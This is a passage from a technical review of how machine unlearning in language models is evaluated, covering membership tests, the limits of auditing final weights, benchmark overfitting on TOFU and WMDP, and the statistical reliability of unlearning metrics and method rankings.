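| CIFAR-10, AllCNN | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The test works well with ResNet-18 and large groups but is much weaker with the smaller AllCNN network. If the F1 score refers to groups from the training data, a test that labeled every group "training data" would get 0.67. The test also needs hundreds of images, which limits its use for personal data, since someone who asks for deletion may have contributed only a handful. An auditor also needs reference examples from the training data, which the developer would have to keep.

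It is not clear that the test measures dependence between examples. The pairing of the two halves is arbitrary, and if we average the formula over all possible shuffles, it becomes

$$\frac{\text{Tr}(KH)\,\text{Tr}(LH)}{(n-1)^3}.$$

Each trace depends on only one of the halves and is larger when the activations in that half differ more from each other. The test may therefore mainly detect that a trained model spreads its training examples further apart than new ones. That would still explain why the test works on retrained models, but an unlearning method might pass it by pushing the forget set's activations closer together, without removing much. The experiments on retrained models can't rule this out because none of those models had been through unlearning.

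*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) uses a condition of statistical independence, which an auditor can check, instead of a comparison with a retrained model. The paper proves that a model that meets this condition and remains accurate also satisfies an approximate version of the usual definition of unlearning.

### What final weights cannot prove

All these metrics test for signs that a model was trained on the forget set. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) ask whether the absence of such signs could ever be proof. They imagine a company that must convince a sceptical outsider that its model no longer depends on certain data.

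Thudi and colleagues start from a common definition, by which a model has unlearned some data if training without that data could have produced the same parameters. Each step of neural network training changes the parameters according to an average over a small batch of examples, and different batches can have the same average, just as 2 and 4 have the same average as 1 and 5. Two different datasets can therefore lead to the same parameters, up to the tiny numerical differences that occur whenever someone repeats a training run on other hardware. They support this with experiments on standard models and datasets.

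If training with or without the data can produce the same parameters, the definition classifies one model as both unlearned and not unlearned. The parameters alone therefore can't establish which data produced them, and Thudi and colleagues find that a record of the training run can't formally prove it either. They conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure, not of the resulting model. A company can prove at most that it ran a suitable procedure, and only if it lets outsiders check. They suggest verifiable computation, a set of techniques for confirming that a calculation was carried out as claimed.

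Thudi and colleagues say that this invalidates every approximate approach that is justified by the model it produces. The argument is convincing as an objection to proofs, but much weaker as an objection to using metrics as evidence, because parameters that could arise in two ways may still be far more likely to arise in one of them. Training without Mira Solberg's unpublished diary could conceivably produce a model that recites it, but anyone who saw such a model would rightly conclude that the diary had been in the training data. Membership inference relies on this kind of difference in probability.

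The argument does not undermine controlled experiments either. Hayes and colleagues trained their own models and knew what each had seen, as did Pawelczyk and colleagues when they planted poisoned examples, so neither group needed proof from the final weights. The definition used in the NeurIPS competition already applies to a procedure, since it compares the range of models that unlearning produces with the range that retraining produces. A good score in such an experiment supports the claim that a method usually works. To extend that claim to a particular deployed model, a company also has to show that it applied the method with the right forget set and the settings the researchers tested.

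## How do unlearning methods come to fit a benchmark?

A good benchmark score is useful only if the method would do about as well on other questions about the same forget set. Researchers who keep adjusting a method against the same questions can end up with one that works on little else. *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full account of this problem for language models.

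Thaker and colleagues surveyed 72 papers from 2024 in a public collection of work on unlearning. In 82 percent of them, researchers judged success with one set of questions about the forget set and another about the retain set. TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31 percent. Both benchmarks' creators had advised caution. The WMDP paper warns that testing on WMDP alone could give a false sense of safety, but Thaker and colleagues cite four papers that tested on nothing else.

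### Questions that combine forget and retain content

Thaker and colleagues changed the benchmark questions only in ways an ordinary user might. They ruled out nonsense strings, other languages and access to the model's weights.

In a modified version of TOFU, each prompt joins a question about a forget-set author to a question about a retain-set author. In one example, a retrained model got the first wrong and the second right, as it should. A model trained to prefer refusals declined to answer either. ECO, which uses a classifier to spot forget-set questions and then corrupts the model's input, did not flag the prompt, and the model named both authors. Over the whole test, both methods had much lower ROUGE scores on retain-set questions when a forget-set question came with them, mostly because the models refused the entire prompt. Scores after gradient ascent were lower to begin with but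 hardly changed, which suggests that the double question isn't hard in itself.

For WMDP, researchers replaced one wrong option in each retain-set question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the text used for unlearning, and left the correct answer in place. The original model's accuracy generally rose, presumably because the new option was easy to rule out. After unlearning with RMU, accuracy on the MMLU general-knowledge test fell by about 28 percentage points, to near chance. A version of RMU with adversarial training, which is supposed to make unlearning more robust, scored below chance in every category.

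Both results have the same explanation. When a benchmark keeps forget-set questions separate from retain-set questions, a method can do well by recognising the forget set's topic and disrupting the answer whenever the topic comes up. The method is then sorting questions into two classes, and neither class is correct for a question that touches both sets.

### Methods that use the test questions

Thaker and colleagues also built a deliberately silly solution to TOFU. It searches each question and answer for the full name of a forget-set author and, if it finds one, replaces the answer with an apology. This filter blocked every forget-set answer when the forget set was 1 or 5 percent of the authors. When the forget set was 10 percent, it blocked 99.7 percent of forget-set answers, missing only one question-answer pair that used the author's last name without the first. It blocked no retain-set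 answers.

The filter works because every pair in TOFU includes the author's name in the question or the answer. If someone asked where a particular novel's author was born and the model replied "In Tolvik", the filter would let Mira Solberg's birthplace through. The filter also fails TOFU's standard of behaving like a retain model, because it returns an apology where a retain model would not. But it would seem nearly perfect if measured only by how often it blocks the answers it should.

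ECO is a less obvious case, because its creators didn't set out to exploit anything. They trained its WMDP classifier on the benchmark's questions instead of the text that WMDP supplies for unlearning. The software that runs the test puts a sentence before every question to announce its topic, and the retain-set topics often included the word "college", while the hazardous ones never did. The classifier learned to look for that word and sorted the questions perfectly. When Thaker and colleagues removed the sentence, its accuracy fell to 37 percent, worse than guessing. (They examined the first version of the ECO paper, from June 2024.)

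Researchers are more likely to consult the test questions when a benchmark doesn't define what the model should forget. TOFU lists the exact training examples to forget. WMDP supplies documents that may or may not have been in the model's training data. RWKU, a benchmark about 200 famous people, gives only their names. The model must also keep "neighbouring" knowledge, so it might have to forget a footballer but remember his team. A developer who has only the footballer's name can't tell whether his winning goal in a cup final should be forgotten or kept without checking which list of test questions includes it.

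The same ambiguity affects the retain set. RMU lowers accuracy on MMLU's virology questions from 52.4 to 25.9 percent, which counts as damage under WMDP. But if the documents to be forgotten teach a good deal of ordinary virology, successful unlearning should cause some of that loss. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) therefore introduces a benchmark, *SUITE*, that marks the boundary between the forget and retain sets in detail. The paper argues that the retain set defines what the model really has to forget.

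### Fitting the wording of the questions

A method can fit a benchmark even if nobody looks at the test. Most unlearning methods train a model on particular sentences, and the effect may not extend to other sentences with the same meaning.

*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) measured this with facts that the experimenters had taught the models. It selected unlearned models that came close to a retrained model on the phrasings used in training, then tested them on new paraphrases. On average, the unlearned models gave the forgotten facts a log-probability 2.82 nats higher than a model that had never learned them, which made the facts about 17 times as probable. Of the models produced by gradient ascent, NPO and a similar method, 77 to 87 percent failed the test on paraphrases. Methods that edited the weights directly generalised better to new phrasings but damaged performance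 on the retain set.

Two other papers find the same pattern. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), models made many errors on the questions used for unlearning but far fewer on differently phrased questions about the same claims. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) automatically generated text related in meaning to the forget set. Across three models, three datasets and two unlearning methods, this text's scores differed substantially from the forget set's, and in the paper's detailed example they indicated less forgetting.

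A model can also reveal a fact without stating it in any wording. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, took 200 facts that each of two language models knew from a database built largely on Wikipedia, and made the model unlearn them. They then asked it about related facts, up to three links away from the target. They gave those that the model still affirmed with some confidence to a judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, which rated from 0 to 5 how firmly the target fact followed from them. If $s_e$ is the rating for fact $e$ before unlearning and $s'_e$ the rating after it, the effectiveness of unlearning over the forget set $F$ is

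$$\text{UES} = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{e \in F} \frac{s_e - s'_e}{s_e}.$$

A drop from 5 to 2 on a single fact gives 0.6, and a value of 1 means nobody could infer the fact any more.

One model, for example, no longer confidently affirmed that the firm B+H Architects had created Brookfield Place in Toronto. But it still affirmed that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties, and that this company owned Brookfield Place. The judge inferred the first fact from the other two. In most settings, unlearning effectiveness was at least 20 percent lower when the judge saw the related facts than when it saw only the target. Some of the percentages overstate the change. One method's effectiveness fell by 74 percent, but only from 0.027 to 0.007, so it had achieved almost nothing by either measure. A stronger method's drop from 0.715 to 0.516 is more informative.

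A model retrained without the sentence about Brookfield Place would still know the related facts, so the leak counts as a failure only if the goal is to keep the fact from users. Such a leak is hard to prevent without hurting performance on the retain set. Wei and colleagues found that when a model kept more than 80 percent of the unrelated facts around a target, it also kept most of the facts that supported the target. The benchmark *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* also reports that, for five methods, answers that required several steps of reasoning were often easier to recover than direct ones.

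### Fitting the answer format

On a multiple-choice test, a model counts as having forgotten the answer if it ranks a wrong letter first. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared this measure with the models' written answers for 12 unlearning methods on WMDP's biology questions. In one example, the correct option was B, and the models unlearned with NPO and RMU both chose D. When they had to write an answer, the NPO model repeated a meaningless string, and the RMU model produced an irrelevant sentence fragment.

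A test that records only the top letter can't distinguish NPO from RMU, though the two methods change the models' scores for the four letters in different ways. NPO pushes all four scores to nearly the same low value, so the choice among the letters is close to arbitrary, and meaningless tokens score higher than any of them. RMU leaves the scores at roughly their old level but changes their order.

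Multiple-choice tests also hide damage to the retain set. The NPO and RMU models did about equally well on multiple-choice tests of general ability, but the NPO model was much worse at following written instructions and solving school maths problems. By contrast, multiple-choice tests make refusal training look weak, presumably because a model that has learned to write "I don't know" still has to rank four letters. On written answers, the results of refusal-based methods vary much more, and the best method looks considerably better.

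The written test has weaknesses too. Fan and colleagues put two worked examples before each question to make the model reply with one of the four options, so it never has to produce an answer unaided. They then count the replies that imply the correct answer, which means a model that outputs only gibberish gets a perfect score for forgetting.

Unlearning results can vary with the question format even when the facts tested are the same. In the study of scientific claims, unlearned models made more errors on true-or-false questions than on multiple-choice ones. Guessing would produce the opposite pattern, with errors on half of true-or-false questions and three quarters of multiple-choice questions with four options. A model that is wrong on well over half of true-or-false questions has probably learned to reverse its answers, which requires retaining the fact. Thaker and colleagues cite a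 similar result by Lynch and colleagues, in which a model that had unlearned Harry Potter through sentence completions still answered multiple-choice questions about the books accurately.

### Fitting the scoring rule

*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* tested a model on TOFU by asking which language an invented author writes in. The original answer was that she "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". After unlearning with NPO, the model answered, "She mainly writes in English."

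| Metric | Before unlearning | After NPO |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Truth Ratio (rescaled) | 0.63 | 0.34 |

All three metrics indicate forgetting, mainly because the new sentence is short and uses different words. A model trained with gradient ascent did even better, scoring zero on all three when it answered a question about another author's parents by repeating the word "always".

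The first failure is the spurious unlearning mentioned earlier, in which probability can shift to similar phrasings. Suppose a model gives "Mira Solberg was born in the port town of Tolvik" a probability of 0.60, "She comes from Tolvik" 0.20, and all other answers together 0.20. Unlearning lowers the first to 0.06. Probabilities must add up to 1, so the other answers gain the 0.54 it lost. If they keep their proportions, "She comes from Tolvik" rises to 0.47. The score for the exact answer has fallen by 90 percent, but the model is now more than twice as likely to reveal the birthplace in the shorter form.

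Measurements during unlearning support this account. Both gradient ascent and NPO at first raised the probability of other answers that were likely under the original model. With gradient ascent the effect disappeared as the model broke down, but with NPO it lasted. A judge model also rated NPO's answers as considerably closer to the original ones than a retrained model's answers were. The example alone would be weak evidence, because a model never trained on text about this author might also answer "English".

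Combining metrics doesn't necessarily help. In the paper's main comparison on the smallest model, NPO and the retrained model both scored 0.58 on a combination of Extraction Strength, Exact Memorization, paraphrased probability and the Truth Ratio. NPO had matched the target score without matching the retrained model's behaviour. (Metrics can be fitted to a benchmark as well, which is a separate problem.)

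### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to hold back some of the questions from developers. Thaker and colleagues recommend using several formats, including at least one that developers haven't seen. *SUITE* trains on direct and reversed questions and tests on paraphrases and multi-step questions. It also checks whether a model has begun to fail on harmless questions that share only a sentence structure or a name with the forget set. Some developers already choose stricter tests for their own methods, as in *CURaTE* (2026), which uses paraphrases because the original questions "would be trivial for our method to solve".

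Adding question formats multiplies the work of testing. *Cascade* (2026) asks about each of 400 TOFU facts in five styles, three of which use three templates each, so every model has to produce 4,400 answers. Researchers can also tune their methods to a format once others have published results on it. A secret test avoids this, but then outsiders can't check the questions for mistakes.

*BLUR* made mixed questions part of a benchmark. These questions catch methods that only sort prompts by topic, but they are harder to score because an evaluator has to decide which part of the answer belongs to which question. When a model's answer had no clear parts, Thaker and colleagues scored the whole text as the answer to the retain-set question, which can lower the model's score for irrelevant reasons. A developer could also beat the test by splitting each prompt into single questions and filtering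 them separately, without removing anything from the model.

Generating new questions automatically makes them harder to prepare for, but someone has to check that they are correct. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, adds that a benchmark should confirm that the model knew the target facts before unlearning. Otherwise, a wrong answer afterward may only mean that the model never knew the fact. Researchers also need to compare the unlearned model with a retain model on the new questions, as they did on the old ones. If the questions change every few months, they have to rerun older methods too, since the new set may be easier or harder.

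Evaluators can also vary the forget set. A random choice of authors may happen to suit a method, whereas a worst-case test looks for the choice on which the method does worst. There are more than $10^{27}$ ways to choose 20 of TOFU's 200 authors, and testing each one requires a new unlearning run, so any search can cover only a tiny fraction. The worst set for one method may be easy for another, so it is unfair to compare methods on a set found by attacking just one of them. The retain set matters too. Ren and colleagues point out that methods tend to do less damage when the retain set resembles the forget set, as it does in TOFU. Real deletion requests may not come with retain data that similar.

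Model judges can recognise a paraphrase that ROUGE misses, but they also make mistakes. Wei and colleagues compared their judge with three PhD students on 50 facts and found a strong correlation. When the judge and the students disagreed, it was sometimes because the judge had overlooked an inference with several steps, and sometimes because the students had missed one among 50 to 100 related facts. The model under test had memorised all 50 facts, and some of the supporting facts were hidden at random. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well the judge handles the garbled or evasive answers that unlearning often produces.

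### A broader test for WMDP

In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) combined several of these remedies in an extension of WMDP. They added 100 harmless "boundary" questions in biology and 100 in cybersecurity, on topics close to the hazardous ones. They also added a set of adversarial tests and report the highest accuracy across the set. The table shows some of their biology results as percentages. SimNPO is a simplified form of NPO.

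| Model | WMDP, asked directly | WMDP, strongest attack | MMLU | Boundary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.9 | – | 58.7 | 98 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 31.7 | 36.4 | 57.6 | 47 |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 69.1 | – | 60.1 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 25.0 | 28.1 | 40.2 | 26 |
| Llama-3-8B, SimNPO | 26.1 | 60.1 | 37.1 | 29 |

After RMU, Zephyr-7B loses about 1 point on MMLU but 51 points on the boundary questions. With 100 questions, the standard error is about 5 points, so a drop this large isn't due to chance. The damage barely affects the MMLU score because few MMLU questions are about microbiology.

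The two Llama models score almost the same when asked directly, but attacks recover far more knowledge from the SimNPO model than from the RMU model. Diamant and colleagues take this as a sign that RMU removes knowledge more robustly. But their figures also show that the RMU model has lost a third of its MMLU accuracy and is close to chance on the harmless questions, so attacks may recover less from it because it is too badly damaged to answer any biology questions.

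The boundary questions need more checking. GPT-5.2 wrote them, and a human expert reviewed the cybersecurity questions, but only language models, including GPT-5.2 itself, reviewed the biology ones. Diamant and colleagues call the questions expert-level, but the original Llama model answered all 100 of the biology questions correctly and only 69 percent of WMDP's. They must be much easier than WMDP's, or their style must reveal the answers. They can still be used to detect damage, but a high score doesn't show that a model has kept advanced knowledge.

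This test has the original problem too. When Diamant and colleagues unlearned models themselves, they chose the settings that most reduced accuracy on WMDP's questions with the least loss on MMLU. Part of the contrast between the WMDP and MMLU columns and the others may therefore come from tuning only on those two benchmarks.

### When is it legitimate to tune on the forget set?

Developers can reply that unlearning differs from ordinary machine learning, in which a model has to handle examples it hasn't seen. A deletion request specifies the exact record to remove, so training on that record isn't cheating. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), which criticises benchmarks for testing image-and-text models on their training examples, accepts part of this argument. Such tests may be adequate if the target is an exact string, such as a password or a credit card number.

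The reply justifies using the data that the model has to forget, but not the questions that test whether it has forgotten. A company that removes Solberg's birthplace may train on every document that mentions it, but the company has begun to fit the test once its choices depend on how the examiner will ask about the birthplace. ECO's classifier clearly fits the test, since the word "college" has nothing to do with hazardous biology.

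One way to check is to have someone who hasn't seen the method write new questions about the same facts after the developer has finished. Let $u$ and $u'$ be the unlearned model's scores on the old and new questions, and $r$ and $r'$ the retain model's. The gap is

$$G = (u' - r') - (u - r).$$

If the unlearned model scores 0.10 on the old questions and 0.30 on the new ones, while the retain model goes from 0.08 to 0.12, the gap is 0.20 − 0.04 = 0.16. Subtracting the retain model's rise corrects for any new questions that are easier to guess. A large gap shows that the forgetting is narrow, but not why. The developer may have tuned on the old questions, or the method may not generalise beyond the sentences it trained on. In TOFU's original set-up, the training examples and the test questions were the same, so nobody could separate the two causes.

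Splitting a benchmark's questions at random does not test whether a method works beyond the benchmark's format, because both halves share that format. Thaker and colleagues trained a simple classifier on half of the WMDP and MMLU questions to decide which ones to block. On the other half, it brought accuracy on hazardous biology down to 31.7 percent, about the same as RMU's 31.2, and kept most of the model's MMLU accuracy. When they trained the same kind of classifier on WMDP's documents, which are not in the test's format, it did no better than chance at recognising the multiple-choice questions.

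Fitting the test matters most when a developer makes a broad claim. For privacy, *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) argues that passing a benchmark's test of forgetting is not in itself evidence that the information is inaccessible. In benchmarks of hazardous knowledge, the questions are only a small sample of what a model should be unable to explain. If a developer tunes on those questions, the score is weak evidence of whether the model can still explain the rest of the subject.

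## Can a metric overfit the testbed that validated it?

Researchers who invent an unlearning metric can download the models that will later be used to judge it. Dorna and colleagues released all of their test models, about 450, and others had downloaded them more than 20,000 times by the time the paper came out. Anyone can use the models to check the published scores, or to adjust a metric until it separates those particular models well, just as developers can adjust an unlearning method to a fixed set of questions.

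### How a metric could come to fit its testbed

Designing a metric involves many small choices, such as which words of the answer to score, which layers to read and where to put a cut-off. Suppose a researcher tries 20 versions of a metric on the 60 pool models and publishes the one with the highest AUC. Even if all 20 have a true AUC of 0.90, the best will score about 0.93 on average by luck. (This assumes the versions' errors have a correlation of 0.8, since they all run on the same models.) That gain would lift a metric from sixth place to a tie for second in the published table, but on new models its AUC would fall back to 0.90.

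The threshold for forgetting has a similar problem, because Dorna and colleagues fit it to the 60 pool models and don't check it on others. The rest of the filtering before the robustness test also affects the results. When they stopped excluding models that had lost more than a fifth of their general performance, the metrics became less robust to quantization.

They then compared unlearning methods using four of the metrics that had done well, on the same TOFU task and with the same small language model. A peculiarity of TOFU could therefore affect the choice of metrics, the settings chosen for each method and the final ranking.

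Three of the researchers, Maini, Lipton and Kolter, had also helped create TOFU and its Truth Ratio, which was the most faithful of the twelve metrics. The overlap isn't evidence of bias, since the models are public and the Truth Ratio came only third overall. But the metric and the testbed are built on the same assumption about what counts as knowledge. The Truth Ratio depends on false answers, and a third of the models in the negative pool were trained on false answers of the same kind.

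Nobody has shown that a published metric overfits this testbed. Most of the twelve metrics, such as ROUGE (2004) and Extraction Strength (2021), are older than the testbed, so they can't have been tuned on it. The risk is greater for metrics invented since, such as the Unlearning Depth Score (UDS). *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* developed UDS with TOFU and validated it on the same task, with a model of the same size.

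### How much separates the leading metrics?

An AUC computed from a limited number of models has a margin of error. Hanley and McNeil published a standard approximation in 1982. For an AUC of $A$, with $n_P$ positive and $n_N$ negative models, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_P-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_N-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_P\, n_N}},$$

where $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$.

With 30 models in each pool, Extraction Strength's AUC of 0.92 has a standard error of 0.037, so its 95 percent interval runs from about 0.85 to 0.99. The Truth Ratio's AUC of 0.95 is well inside that interval. Some of the error cancels out when the two metrics are compared, because both run on the same models. But even if their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the 0.03 difference is only about 1.3 standard errors. The gap between the Truth Ratio and ROUGE, which has an AUC of 0.79, is about three standard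 errors even if the correlation is only 0.5. The pools are therefore large enough to separate strong metrics from weak ones, but too small to rank the top six.

The formula also assumes that the models are independent. They aren't, because each pool comes from 15 training runs, with two copies saved from each. If the second copy adds no information, the standard error for Extraction Strength rises to 0.053. All the runs start from the same language model, and each pool contains only three kinds of training data, so the result is only weak evidence of how a metric would handle a fourth kind.

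*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* provides a partial check, because it scored the same twelve metrics on pools of the same design. The metrics' order hardly changed (the rank correlation is about 0.97), but their AUCs moved by 0.036 on average, about one standard error, so the second decimal place means little. Exact Memorization's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.82. Chance could explain such changes if the second set of pools was newly trained, but if it consisted of the models already released, the differences must come from how the two teams computed the metrics.

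The older metrics also give a baseline for detecting overfitting. Their AUCs fell slightly on the second set of pools, although nobody had tuned them on the first. A metric designed on one testbed should be suspected of overfitting only if, on another testbed of the same design, its AUC falls by clearly more than theirs did.

### Which results recur on other testbeds?

*Open-MMUnlearning* applied the same general scheme to a model that answers questions about pictures. The table gives the faithfulness and overall scores of the seven metrics that appear in all three experiments.

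| Metric | Faithfulness: TOFU | Faithfulness: TOFU, second test | Faithfulness: images and text | Overall: TOFU | Overall: TOFU, second test | Overall: images and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Ratio | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Probability | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| Membership inference, LOSS | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
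| Membership inference, ZLib | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Membership inference, MinK | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Membership inference, MinK++ | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.49 |

MinK++ has the lowest overall score of the four membership metrics every time. Extraction Strength, which the image experiment left out, was the best of the original twelve in both TOFU tests, and Wang and colleagues had already recommended it on different grounds. Few other results hold across the experiments. The rank correlation for faithfulness between the first TOFU test and the image experiment is about −0.3. With seven metrics, that is compatible with no relation, but it is not evidence of agreement.

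ROUGE's rise from last place in faithfulness to second may partly come from how the pools were built. In TOFU's positive pool, some models learned the facts from reworded answers. For the image experiment, GPT-4o reworded the questions and expanded the answers. Models trained on the reworded questions would still have learned the original wording of the answers, and ROUGE and BLEU measure overlap with that wording. *Open-MMUnlearning* warns that the success of such metrics may depend on this overlap.

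The high robustness scores for images are also hard to compare with the earlier ones, because the quantization formula in *Open-MMUnlearning* uses scores that rise with forgetting, whereas Dorna and colleagues use scores that rise with knowledge. A rise in a knowledge score from 0.1 to 0.4 gets 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, under the formula Dorna and colleagues intended, but 0.6/0.9, or 0.67, under the one in *Open-MMUnlearning*.

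Quantization and relearning may also have had little knowledge to recover. In the paper's comparison of unlearning methods, the original model got 13.5 percent of the fill-in-the-blank questions about the forget set right, and the retain model got 12.5 percent. Their ROUGE scores were 0.24 and 0.21, though the original model gave the correct answers a higher probability (0.50 against 0.25). If the models in the robustness test had learned as little, quantization and relearning could hardly have recovered much, and most text-based metrics would look stable.

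The most faithful metrics in the two newer experiments are UDS, with an AUC of 0.971, and the KS-Test, which compares Truth Ratios as TOFU's Forget Quality does and has an AUC of 0.991 on images. Both use a retain model as their reference, and retain models make up a third of each negative pool. This gives them an advantage that they might not have against other kinds of ignorant model. The advantage isn't enough on its own, though, since CKA uses the same reference and reached only 0.65.

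These changes in ranking don't prove overfitting, because the tasks also differ. A metric can work on invented biographies and fail on pictures even if nobody tuned it on either. To show overfitting, a researcher would need to test the metric on new models for the same task.

### A perfect score under different criteria

In *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning*, Miao, Hu and colleagues (2025) judge metrics by other standards. A metric is practical if it doesn't need a retrained model. It is exact if it gives the retain model the best possible score and the original model the worst. It is robust if its score stays the same when developers later unlearn other data or train the model on unrelated data.

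A metric with a high AUC can still fail these criteria. One that gives 0.4 to every model that lacks the knowledge and 0.9 to every model that has it has an AUC of 1, but it isn't exact, because neither score is at an end of the scale. The KS-Test and the full version of UDS fail on practicality, although each had the highest AUC in its own testbed.

Miao and colleagues also propose a metric, DCUE, which works as follows:

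1. A language model picks out the words in each correct answer that carry the fact.
2. The evaluator records the probabilities that the unlearned model gives those words, and does the same for the public model from which developers had fine-tuned the original.
3. The evaluator measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities. This is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions.
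4. The evaluator repeats this on questions that neither model trained on and subtracts the result, with zero as the lower limit. This corrects for the effect of the retain set.
5. A statistical test turns the remaining distance into a p-value. A value near 1 counts as complete forgetting.

DCUE scored 1.0000 for both exactness and robustness in every test on two language models, while ROUGE on ordinary questions scored between 0.43 and 0.66 for exactness. But the tests are easier to pass than these scores suggest. The exactness test uses only the two extremes, the original model and the retain model. The robustness test starts from the retain model, which already has the maximum score and contains no hidden knowledge that later training could reveal. A rule that returned 1 for small distances and 0 for all others could also pass.

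In practice, DCUE behaves much like that rule. The next table shows the p-values for two samples of 400 probabilities each.

| Remaining distance | p-value |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.20 | 0.0000002 |
| 0.40 | about $3 \times 10^{-28}$ |

If the original model is at a distance of 0.40, a model that has moved halfway to the retain model still scores practically zero. Miao and colleagues tested six unlearning methods on Phi-1.5 with a 10 percent forget set, and all six scored below $10^{-25}$. They conclude that current methods don't achieve complete unlearning. That may be right, but the scores would look almost the same if the methods had removed half the knowledge.

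The scores also depend on the size of the forget set. The original Phi-1.5 model scored about $5 \times 10^{-5}$ with a 2 percent forget set and $2 \times 10^{-60}$ with a 20 percent one. It had trained on the forget set in both cases, but a larger sample makes the same distance more statistically significant.

### How the choice of metrics reorders the methods

Uncertainty about metrics also makes rankings based on them uncertain. Dorna and colleagues compared eight methods by forgetting, privacy and utility. The forgetting score combines four metrics of knowledge, and a higher score means that less knowledge remains. Privacy measures how closely a model's results under membership inference match the retain model's, and utility covers general performance and fluency. The harmonic means below are theirs, except for the retain model's 0.47, and the arithmetic means are calculated from the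 same scores.

| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Harmonic mean of all three | Harmonic mean without privacy | Arithmetic mean of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
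| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Retain model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.77 |

Including privacy in the ranking moves GradDiff (gradient difference) from first place to last. With an arithmetic mean, it comes second even when privacy is included, because a high score can then make up for one near zero.

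The ranking without privacy counts only forgetting and utility, so it rewards over-unlearning. Six of the eight methods beat the retain model, which never saw the forget set and should be the ideal. (The published table gives the retain model a score of 0.58 in this ranking, but the model's component scores give 0.47.)

The full ranking also depends partly on how the methods were tuned. Dorna and colleagues ran 27 tuning trials for each method and kept the settings with the best combination of forgetting and utility. They left privacy out because a developer normally has no retain model to measure it with. This selected a very aggressive version of GradDiff, which then scored poorly on privacy. GradDiff ranked last, but a less aggressive version might have ranked higher.

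In *Open-MMUnlearning*, which uses arithmetic means, the same method tied for first place with 0.647. The retain model, which represents perfect unlearning, scored 0.638, only 0.016 more than the 0.622 of the original model, which hadn't forgotten anything. Most differences between methods on this scale are therefore hard to interpret. *Open-MMUnlearning* also chose each method's best version using the same data on which it reports results, and it warns that the results may be optimistic.

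### Renewing a testbed, step by step

New test models are most useful when they settle a question the old ones left open. The following example again uses the novelist Mira Solberg, and all its scores are invented.

An evaluator runs every metric on a collection of unlearned models and looks for opposite results. On one group of models, Extraction Strength is close to zero, but a new metric based on hidden states indicates that the models still encode Solberg's birthplace. Nobody knows which metric is right, because there is no record of what these models have retained.

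To settle the question, the evaluator builds a group of models that certainly contain the facts but don't state them. Following the design Deeb and Roger used to check their relearning attack, the evaluator takes several retain models, trains the first half of each model's layers on the forget set, and then trains only the second half until the model stops naming Tolvik.

A testbed can add **matched negatives**, which are other retain models that go through the same two stages, but with Bergen as Solberg's birthplace in the first. They get the same amount of training and the same kind of suppression, but never learn the true facts. Without them, a metric could separate the groups just by detecting that the later layers were trained to suppress an answer.

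The evaluator can hold some models back by releasing five of each kind and keeping ten others private. The private models use a different base model and different authors, because a metric fitted to the public models would probably also do well on private models that differed only in their random starting points.

**Rescore the old metrics along with the new one.** These are the results on the public models:

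| Models | Extraction Strength | Hidden-state metric |
|---|---|---|
| With the facts | 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 | 0.30, 0.48, 0.55, 0.62, 0.70 |
| Without the facts | 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 | 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20, 0.35 |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.96 |

The hidden-state metric was right for this kind of concealment. It gives the private models with the facts scores of 0.15, 0.25, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.60, and those without them 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.35. The model with the facts scores higher in 20 of the 25 possible pairs, so the metric's AUC is 0.80.

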